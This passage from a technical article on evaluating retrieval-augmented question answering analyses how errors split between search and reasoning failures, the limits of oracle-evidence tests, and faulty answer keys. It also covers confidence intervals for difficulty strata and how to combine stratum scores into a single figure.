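When retrieval returned complete evidence, the reader answered 50 of 64 questions correctly, a conditional accuracy of 78%. The ten right answers with incomplete evidence must have come from memory, a shortcut or some other passage. With oracle evidence, the reader answered 86% of the questions for which retrieval had been complete and 75% of those for which it had been incomplete correctly, so the second group was also somewhat harder.

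Of the 14 wrong answers with complete evidence, three are refusals. Another five become right when the reader sees only the supporting passages, which suggests that it had overlooked something among the others. The remaining six stay wrong, so the reader probably combined the facts incorrectly. The 45 rejected answers therefore divide as follows:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| Supporting passage never reached the reader | 26 |
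| Fact overlooked | 5 |
| Facts wrongly combined | 6 |
| Refusal despite complete evidence | 3 |
| Right answer marked wrong | 5 |

Oracle evidence corrects only 17 of the 26 errors in the first row. The other nine have a second problem, so better search alone would not fix them. Subtracting the two accuracies would miscount the search failures. Oracle evidence raises accuracy from 60% to 82%, but the 22 errors it corrects include the five overlooked facts and leave out the nine questions with two problems.

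The least certain part is telling whether a model overlooked a fact or combined the facts wrongly. A model's answer can change by chance between attempts, so researchers should repeat both conditions several times. They can also ask for each fact separately, as in measurements of the compositionality gap, while keeping the same passages in the prompt.

### Sorting real errors

Wei and colleagues assigned each wrong answer one cause, checking for the causes in a fixed order. They first removed answers that contained the reference text but were rejected by the judge model. They then separated refusals, followed by errors made with all the evidence present, and finally errors made with a supporting passage missing.

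They compared A-RAG with their own system, ExecutionRAG, which adds a checklist of sub-questions that the agent has yet to answer. Both used GPT-4o mini and the same retriever:

| Cause | A-RAG | ExecutionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rejected an answer containing the reference | 81 | 91 |
| Refusal | 36 | 70 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 |
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

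The checklist is meant to fix a failure that can be mistaken for a retrieval failure. One question asks who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but A-RAG settled on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The needed passage is missing from the log because A-RAG never searched for it. ExecutionRAG kept Douglass on its checklist and found the answer, Helen Pitts Douglass. Both systems used the same retriever and documents, so A-RAG could have retrieved any passage that only ExecutionRAG found.

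The fall from 382 to 234 probably overstates how much evidence the checklist recovered. ExecutionRAG's reasoning errors include cases where it ticked off a sub-question without having the evidence. A-RAG has no checklist, so the same mistake usually counts as missing evidence, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. If all 138 reasoning errors were of this kind, missing evidence would account for 372 of ExecutionRAG's errors in the last two categories, almost as many as A-RAG's 382. The true reduction in these categories is between 10 and 148.

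### Refusals and marking errors

The 81 answers in the first row are 15% of A-RAG's 551 apparent errors. Some may really be wrong, such as answers that hedge between two dates. But an engineer who treated all 551 as errors might waste time looking for faults in correct answers.

How a scorer reads answers can reverse a result. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, compared a prompt that told models to use only the supplied facts with one that also allowed their own knowledge. The first prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", while the second let models reply freely. The restriction seemed to raise F1 by 0.039 when the scorer read only the "Answer:" line, but to lower it by 0.045 when the scorer could also read free-form replies. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same replies. Canedo concluded that the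 experiment could not measure the effect of the restriction.

Marking errors can also be hard to tell from reasoning errors. One chemistry question asks for a field of study, and the reference answer is "uranium chemistry". A model that had retrieved the right sentence answered "actinide chemistry", the broader field. The researchers counted this as a failure to use the evidence, but a more lenient marker might have accepted it.

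Refusals need the same care, because a system that refuses for lack of evidence may be doing what its users want. Syahfaril and colleagues examined 42 refusals and found that the reader had all the supporting passages in only five. In 32, the search had found the first passage but not the second. A-RAG puts refusals in their own category before checking the evidence, so its count doesn't show how many were justified.

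The prompt also affects refusals. Without supplied facts, Canedo's models had an F1 of 0.035 when told to use only the supplied facts and 0.299 when allowed to answer from memory. An early version of the study used the restrictive prompt with facts and the one allowing answers from memory without them, and the facts appeared to hurt performance on three- and four-hop questions. When both conditions used the restrictive prompt, the facts raised F1 by 0.268 on three-hop questions, and the four-hop result was inconclusive. Canedo retracted the original finding.

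### Whether search or reasoning causes more errors

On MuSiQue, missing evidence accounts for most of A-RAG's errors. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite on 1,186 questions from the chemistry benchmark by Khodadad and colleagues. It tested 11 models, each of which could search up to five times and received ten passages per search. On the questions that each model could not answer from memory, an average of 58.6% of the wrong answers came after the search had covered every hop. In these cases, the model picked the wrong entity, answered too vaguely or merged several entities.

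In chemistry, accuracy averaged 77.9% when the search covered every hop and 49.2% when it missed one. But the search missed a hop on only about 16% of questions, so most errors occurred on questions where it had covered every hop.

Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, found both patterns in a single study. They gave four models the same three retrieved chunks per question and reported accuracy with complete and incomplete evidence. The last column follows from their figures:

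| Questions | Accuracy, complete evidence | Accuracy, incomplete evidence | Errors made with complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | 97.7% | 34.6% | 1% |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 95.3% | 71.4% | 50% |
| PubLayNet, multi-hop | 56.5% | 0.0% | 80% |

PubLayNet consists of page images from scientific articles, and each of these multi-hop questions concerns a single page. The retriever found the right page for 90% of them, so few errors could come from missing it. On HotpotQA's bridge questions, it found both articles for only 22%, and nearly every error came from the other 78%. Both datasets were tested with the same readers and retrieval method, so the dataset must explain most of the difference. The sets are small, with 30 PubLayNet questions and 50 of each HotpotQA type, but a contrast between 1% and 80% is too large to be chance.

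Part of the dataset's effect comes from what models already know. They answered a third or more of the HotpotQA questions without complete evidence, but none of the PubLayNet ones. *SHREK* reports a similar contrast between datasets when it compares its retriever with the published results of another, HippoRAG 2. SHREK's recall was 13.2 points lower on Natural Questions, but its F1 was only 0.6 points lower. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its recall was 9.5 points lower and its F1 was 9.7 points lower. The number of passages a retriever misses therefore doesn't show how many questions the model will get wrong without them.

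In the one direct test, changing the retriever had little effect on the share of errors caused by missing evidence. When Wei and colleagues replaced A-RAG's embedding model, that share fell from 69% to 66%. Retrieval settings may matter more. The chemistry models could read far more passages than Jonah and colleagues' reader models, which makes missing evidence less likely but gives a model more text to misread.

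The reader model affects accuracy. With SHREK's retrieved passages held fixed, replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.3 70B raised F1 from 44.2 to 52.0 on MuSiQue and from 68.2 to 75.5 on HotpotQA. In an agent, changing the model also changes which evidence is retrieved. With the same retriever, GPT-5 missed a hop on 29% of the chemistry questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 8.5%. GPT-5 often answered after a single search.

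Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies define successful retrieval. Astaraki and colleagues had a language model check the logs and count a hop as covered if any retrieved text mentioned the hop's main entity or relation. A passage can name a compound without giving the fact the question needs, so this probably makes search look better than it was. Jonah and colleagues' rule is also generous, because it counts any chunk from the right page or article as a success. A stricter test was applied to A-RAG's errors, which looked for the particular supporting passage. This test could match only 87.9% of those passages to the searchable text and did not count other passages with the same fact, so it may make search look worse than it was.

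### What oracle evidence changes besides the search

The main objection to the oracle test is that it removes distractors as well as supplying the right passages. If accuracy rises, the reader may have improved because it had fewer distractors, not because it had more evidence. This is why the five overlooked facts in the example of 100 questions looked like search failures when researchers only subtracted one accuracy from the other.

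Canedo's study suggests that some distractors hardly matter. Across 30,841 trials on 125 questions, it gave models facts from Wikidata as short statements, without a retriever. In one experiment, every prompt had 50 facts, including the chain that led to the answer. Replacing all the facts outside the chain with ones from an unrelated question changed F1 by only 0.003. Removing them didn't measurably help either. On 77 questions, F1 was 0.752 with the chain alone and 0.730 with 50 facts, a difference that chance could explain. But when models received another question's facts, without the chain, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231, even though they were free to use their own knowledge.

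These results don't settle the objection for ordinary RAG systems, because a retriever selects passages that resemble the question. Min and colleagues' one-paragraph reader lost about 20 points when they replaced its distractors with more misleading ones. In the chemistry study, accuracy was 84.8% across most searches but 30.9% when the results centered on a similar but wrong family of compounds. Hard questions may attract more misleading passages, so those passages may not have caused the whole difference. But they do seem to make the reading task harder than it is with oracle evidence.

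Oracle evidence isn't always an upper limit, either. All 11 chemistry models did better when they searched for themselves, averaging 80.9% against 69.1% with oracle evidence. Subtracting one from the other would give a negative number of search failures. For three of the models, Astaraki and colleagues added a condition in which the model had oracle evidence and an instruction to reason step by step:

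| Model | Oracle evidence | Oracle evidence, with steps | Own searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Most of the advantage came from writing out steps, which the search procedure required and the plain oracle test did not. Astaraki and colleagues attribute the remaining 3 to 4 points or so to evidence arriving gradually, which lets a model work on one part at a time. The searches also returned passages outside the oracle set, which may have helped. Canedo found that supplying the correct facts one step at a time lowered F1 from 0.578 to 0.520. However, Canedo fixed the steps in advance, whereas the chemistry models chose each search themselves.

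Researchers also need to check that oracle evidence contains the answer. In Canedo's study, only 92 of 117 answerable questions had all their reference answers among the supplied facts. One question asked where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, but the supplied facts were about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, so failing it did not show that a model was weak at reasoning.

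A better test of the search would keep the retrieved passages and add only the missing ones. Jonah and colleagues came close by using a knowledge graph to add up to two chunks to the original three. On HotpotQA's bridge questions, the share of questions with complete evidence rose from 22% to 46%, and average accuracy rose from 48.5% to 65.5%. Removing distractors can't explain the gain, because the original ones were still there. On comparison questions, 86% of which already had complete evidence, the same method raised accuracy by only 1 point, which suggests that extra text alone did little.

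Conditional accuracy on the bridge questions fell from 97.7% to 91.3% at the same time because, as Jonah and colleagues point out, better retrieval had moved harder questions into the group with complete evidence. An engineer who watched only conditional accuracy would have concluded that the readers had gotten worse.

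## How many difficulty groups to use and how certain each score is

Splitting a test into more difficulty groups can show more exactly where a system fails, but it leaves fewer questions in each group, so each score becomes less certain. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the approximate 95% interval for its accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The part after the ± is the margin of error. If researchers repeatedly drew n questions of the same kind and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy on such questions.

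For a system that gets half of its questions right, the margin grows quickly as researchers divide a test of 800 questions:

| Groups | Questions in each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 200 | 6.9 points |
| 16 | 50 | 13.9 points |

With 50 questions in a cell, roughly the average in *GRADE*'s matrix, a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 64%. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. A margin of 5 points at 50% accuracy requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384 questions per cell. A matrix of 16 cells would need about 6,100 in total.

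Differences between groups are less certain than the scores themselves, because chance affects both scores. With 50 questions in each group, two scores must differ by about 20 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. On the Indian regulation benchmark, three of the twelve models became steadily less accurate from easy to hard questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by 8 points, but with 160 easy questions and 64 hard ones, the margin of error for that difference is about 10 points. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy fell by 6 points, with a margin of about 12. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by more than the margin (14 points against 13), and the marking method may explain that drop.

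The simple formula is unreliable for scores near 0% and 100%. If a system answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, a corrected version that Pall uses in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, runs from 84% to 100% in this case.

When researchers rank systems on the same questions, only the questions on which the systems differ affect the order. If k of Pall's 12 models answer a question correctly, that question separates k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs of models. This is 0 pairs if all 12 models are right or all are wrong, and 36 if they split evenly. Of the 406 questions, 134 supplied 69% of all these separations, so the ranking rests on less evidence than the size of the benchmark suggests.

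### Repeated runs and shared documents

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. In Sánchez's data-room audit, GPT-5.6 Sol answered seven five-hop questions three times each and got 14 of the 21 answers right. Treating those answers as independent gives a score of 67% with a margin of 20 points. If the marks for repeated runs of the same question have correlation ρ, the margin is multiplied by √(1 + 2ρ). It is about 29 points if ρ is 0.5, and approaches 35 if the runs nearly always agree, because the second and third runs then add almost no information.

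Questions about the same document cause a similar problem. Pall's 406 questions come from 34 documents, one of which supplied 63 of them, so a model that misunderstands one long document can lose many marks. Pall therefore resampled whole documents instead of single questions to test differences between models.

Extra runs reduce only one kind of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and enough repeated runs will give a precise estimate of it. Generalized accuracy is the model's performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimating it precisely requires more questions, because the estimate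 also depends on which ones the benchmark's makers happened to choose. Someone who wants to know how a system will handle users' three-hop questions needs generalized accuracy.

The best use of a testing budget can differ between strata with the same score. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, language models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On word problems about small tables, their results were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more between questions, so adding questions would help most. When the models judged whether arguments were valid, their results on the same question were less consistent, so extra runs would help more.

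### Finding a weak cell by chance

The lowest score in a 16-cell matrix may be due to chance alone. If a system's true accuracy were 50% in every cell and each cell had 50 questions, the best and worst cells would differ by about 25 points on average, and the worst would typically score about 38%. If an engineer changed the system to improve that cell and retested the cell on fresh questions, its score would probably rise to about 50% even if the change had done nothing.

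A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. Across 16 independent cells, the chance that at least one interval misses is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For 16 cells of 50 questions, it widens each margin from 14 points to 21.

Pall compared one human reader with twelve models. On the same 60 questions, the reader scored 80.0% and Gemma 3 4B scored 66.7%. The difference had a p-value of 0.02, which would usually count as significant in a single test. Correcting for twelve tests lowers the threshold to 0.0042, and at that threshold no model differed significantly from the reader.

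Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing a few comparisons before they see the results. *GRADE* compares its easiest and hardest corner cells, which is fairly safe because the labels determine which cells those are. A single test for a trend from easy to hard is more sensitive than 16 separate tests because it uses every question at once.

### Two, four or eight categories

Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, looked for the most useful number of categories. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 5,872 questions from web pages. For their main experiment, they varied a question's complexity, the type of answer it required, or how far its wording differed from the source, and generated separate sets with two, four and eight categories for each. A RAG system that used BM25 and a 10-billion-parameter reader answered the questions. Each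 answer's score was the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's.

Their measure of a useful split is the standard deviation of the categories' average scores, which is high when the categories differ a lot:

| Dimension | Two categories | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Answer type | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Wording | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

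Fensore and colleagues conclude that complexity benefits from eight categories and the other two dimensions from four. But smaller categories differ more by chance, and the smallest had 38 questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.016 with two categories, 0.022 with four and 0.027 with eight. On that assumption, much of the rise for complexity is real, but the eight wording categories differ by little more than they would by chance.

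They also wanted to know whether small categories cleanly subdivide the larger one above them, which they call the parent. Their coherence ratio is

spread of subcategory scores / (|parent's score − average subcategory score| + 0.001)

Two subcategories that score 0.70 and 0.76 have a spread of 0.03 around an average of 0.73. If the parent scores 0.72, the ratio is 0.03 / 0.011 = 2.7, and the researchers regard anything above 2 as a good split. If the parent scores 0.80, the ratio is 0.42. The parent's score can differ this much from its subcategories' average because each level has its own questions. A low ratio suggests that the narrower instructions produced a different kind of question rather than a finer division of the same kind.

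The average ratio was 1.44 for answer type and 0.40 for complexity. The best split reported, with a ratio of 3.31, divided "summary or explanation" into condensed summaries and extracted sentences. The eight complexity categories separated the scores best, but they did not neatly subdivide the four above them or follow the intended order of difficulty. Questions that compare concepts scored higher (0.766) than questions that ask for a single entity (0.636), possibly because similarity scores are high for long answers that are roughly on topic.

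Human annotators also had trouble with the finest labels. Their agreement was 28.6%, even counting matches with the parent category, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. All the results come from one retriever and one reader, so the best number of categories may differ for another system.

Measuring an interaction between two dimensions takes especially many questions. In a separate experiment with about 250 questions in each of four cells, complex questions scored 0.035 higher than simple ones when the wording matched the source, and the two scored the same when it didn't. Fensore and colleagues describe the two effects as largely independent. If individual scores again had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on the difference between those two gaps would be about 0.05, so 1,000 questions would not be enough to tell whether the dimensions interact.

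### Why faulty questions collect among the hard ones

More questions don't help if their answer keys are wrong, and questions with wrong keys tend to look hard. The share of faulty questions among those a system fails is

share faulty overall × share of faulty questions failed / share of all questions failed

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are faulty, and a system fails 95% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It fails about 14% of the test, and a third of its apparent errors come from faulty questions. If a better system still fails 95% of the faulty questions but only 2% of the sound ones, faulty questions account for 71% of its apparent errors. As systems improve, a difficulty group made up of the questions they fail therefore contains a growing proportion of faulty questions.

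Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a set of photographs. Other researchers had relabeled its 50,000 validation images by hand. Overall, 11.1% of these images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, which is what someone collecting hard examples would want.

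Answer keys for text can be just as bad. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks, mostly on questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. They attributed 194 to faults in the question or reference answer, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after 86 faulty questions were removed and the grading was changed. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the rise isn't an exact measure of the faults' effect.

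Easy benchmarks have the same problem once models have nearly solved them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that the share of faulty questions in GSM8K and three other benchmarks was larger than leading models' reported error rates. Land's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used models' results to flag suspicious questions and found that 81% of the flagged questions were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

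But many questions are hard without being defective. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, attributed only 342 of 5,808 wrong responses (6%) to defective questions. The formula predicts part of the contrast with physics, because *KLEAR* counts every wrong response, whereas Ansari and colleagues mostly examined questions that a very strong model always failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys and concluded that the remaining questions were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question.

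Missing context is another common fault. On *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of questions from professional finance exams, all 17 models failed the same 188 questions, and 141 of those lacked some of the context needed to answer them. On 41 of the 188, every model chose the same wrong option, which could mean that the models made the same mistake or that the answer key is wrong.

Multi-hop questions have more places for a fault. If each hop has a 2% chance of containing one, about 8% of four-hop questions will be faulty. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) tested six models on 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which should have produced 1,440 responses, but kept 1,080 after removing examples whose context did not contain the answer. Auditors of *AgentHop* withdrew 35 questions, about half of them because software had failed to extract a paper's text correctly. *HopWeaver*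 (2025), which presents a method for generating multi-hop questions, gives more reassuring evidence. GPT-4o missed 49 of 100 questions under exact-match scoring, and the researchers attributed two of those misses to insufficient evidence, 29 to bad reasoning and 18 to the format of a correct answer. None of these studies compares fault rates by number of hops.

Careful checking can remove most of the excess label errors. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but its makers had people select the clear ones. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. The safest check for a stratified test is to audit a random sample from every stratum, including questions the system got right. If auditors look only at failures, their corrections can only raise the score, and they will miss cases where a wrong answer matched a wrong key.

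### Putting the strata back into one figure

Readers often want a single number even when they have the breakdown. Averaging by the test's own mix is only one way to get it. Take two systems, V and W, with these accuracies:

| Hops | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 88% |
| Two | 80% | 72% |
| Three | 60% | 55% |
| Four | 10% | 30% |

Which one comes out ahead depends on the summary:

| Summary | V | W |
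|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each stratum | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| Weights for expected use (60%, 25%, 10%, 5%) | 85.3% | 77.8% |
| Worst stratum | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Geometric mean | 46.6% | 56.9% |
| Weights rising with difficulty (1, 2, 3, 4) | 47.8% | 51.7% |

Weighting all strata equally stops a large stratum from dominating the overall score, but it makes the systems look almost identical and gives four-hop questions as much influence as one-hop questions, even if four-hop questions are rare. A score weighted by expected use predicts how often users will get a right answer, but it favors V and hides its near-total failure on four-hop questions, which matters if those questions have serious consequences.

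The worst stratum's score shows that failure but doesn't reflect results in the other strata, so V could drop from 98% to 50% on one-hop questions without changing it. This score also tends to underestimate accuracy when strata are small. If true accuracy were 50% in each of four strata of 50 questions, the lowest measured score would average about 43%.

The geometric mean of the accuracies in K strata is the Kth root of their product. Doubling the accuracy in any stratum therefore raises the mean by the same factor, whether from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. If the accuracy in any stratum is zero, the mean is zero, so researchers usually replace zeros with a small positive number.

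Information retrieval researchers adopted this measure because users notice complete failures. The Robust track at TREC, NIST's annual evaluation of search systems, focused on the topics that systems handled worst. In describing the track's first year, Voorhees argued that a few complete failures can make people stop using a system, although ordinary averages barely penalize them. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Retrieval Track*, Voorhees (2005) tested a geometric mean on 250 topics and found that it showed promise for emphasizing topics with poor results while remaining fairly stable.

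In *GMAP*, Beitzel, Jensen and Frieder (2009) define the measure as the geometric mean, across all topics, of a system's average precision, a score for how well it ranks relevant documents. The choice of mean can change which system ranks higher. In TREC's *Robust track results*, an RMIT University run that searched with each topic's description has an arithmetic mean of 0.1598 and a geometric mean of 0.0661, while another RMIT run that used only the topic titles has 0.1566 and 0.0886. The title-only run was slightly worse on average but did better on the topics with very low scores.

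The geometric mean became the main measure in 2005, when the track reused 50 difficult topics with a different document collection. Voorhees (2006) reports in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Robust Retrieval Track* that the topics' relative difficulty changed, so systems that did poorly on a topic in one collection did not always do poorly on it in the other. TREC could apply the geometric mean to single topics because average precision can take any value between 0 and 1. Question answering marks are usually 0 or 1, so researchers have to average them within strata before taking the geometric mean.

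The last row of the table gives more credit for harder questions, with weights chosen by hand. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, derive the weights from the results instead:

- A model's competency is proportional to the sum of difficulty / S over the questions it answers correctly, where S is the number of models that solved each question.
- A question's difficulty is proportional to the sum of competency / F over the models that fail it, where F is the number of questions each model failed.

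Each score depends on the other, so a computer starts with equal values and updates them in turn until they settle. To make sure they settle, the method adds a small constant share at each step, as Google's PageRank does for web pages. Zhang and colleagues applied it to 30 models and 35,550 questions. About 92% of model pairs kept the same order as under plain accuracy. In one exception, Qwen2-0.5B (20.2% accuracy) ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite (30.5%) because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions, compared with 2.4% for DeepSeek-Chat-Lite.

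Qwen's lead on hard questions in that example may be luck, because many of the questions are multiple-choice and a random guess would be right more than 5.5% of the time on most of them. Faulty questions increase the role of luck. If capable models all fail a question because its answer key is wrong, the question gets a high difficulty score, and a weak model that happens to give the keyed answer earns extra credit. Zhang and colleagues exclude questions that every model fails, but a faulty question stays in if even one model matches its key by chance.

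The weights also depend on which models take part. *EIP*, a conference summary of the same work by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, reports 90% agreement with people's majority judgments of difficulty when all the models set the scores, but only 38.6% when just the large ones did.

### What a stratified report should state

The draft guide announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims broader than a test supports, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. A report that splits accuracy by difficulty needs at least four things:

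- who or what assigned the difficulty labels, by what rule, and whether this happened before the test;
- the number of questions in each stratum, with repeated runs counted separately;
- an interval for each score, and the number of comparisons the researchers made;
- each stratum's share of the test and, if known, its share of the questions users ask.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Indian benchmark, where one annotator labeled the questions by number of reasoning steps before the test, the results would look like this:

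| Stratum | Questions | Share of test | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 160 | 39.4% | 92.5% | 87.3% to 95.7% |
| Medium | 182 | 44.8% | 89.0% | 83.6% to 92.8% |
| Hard | 64 | 15.8% | 84.4% | 73.6% to 91.3% |

These intervals treat every question as independent, so they are probably too narrow for questions drawn from only 34 documents.
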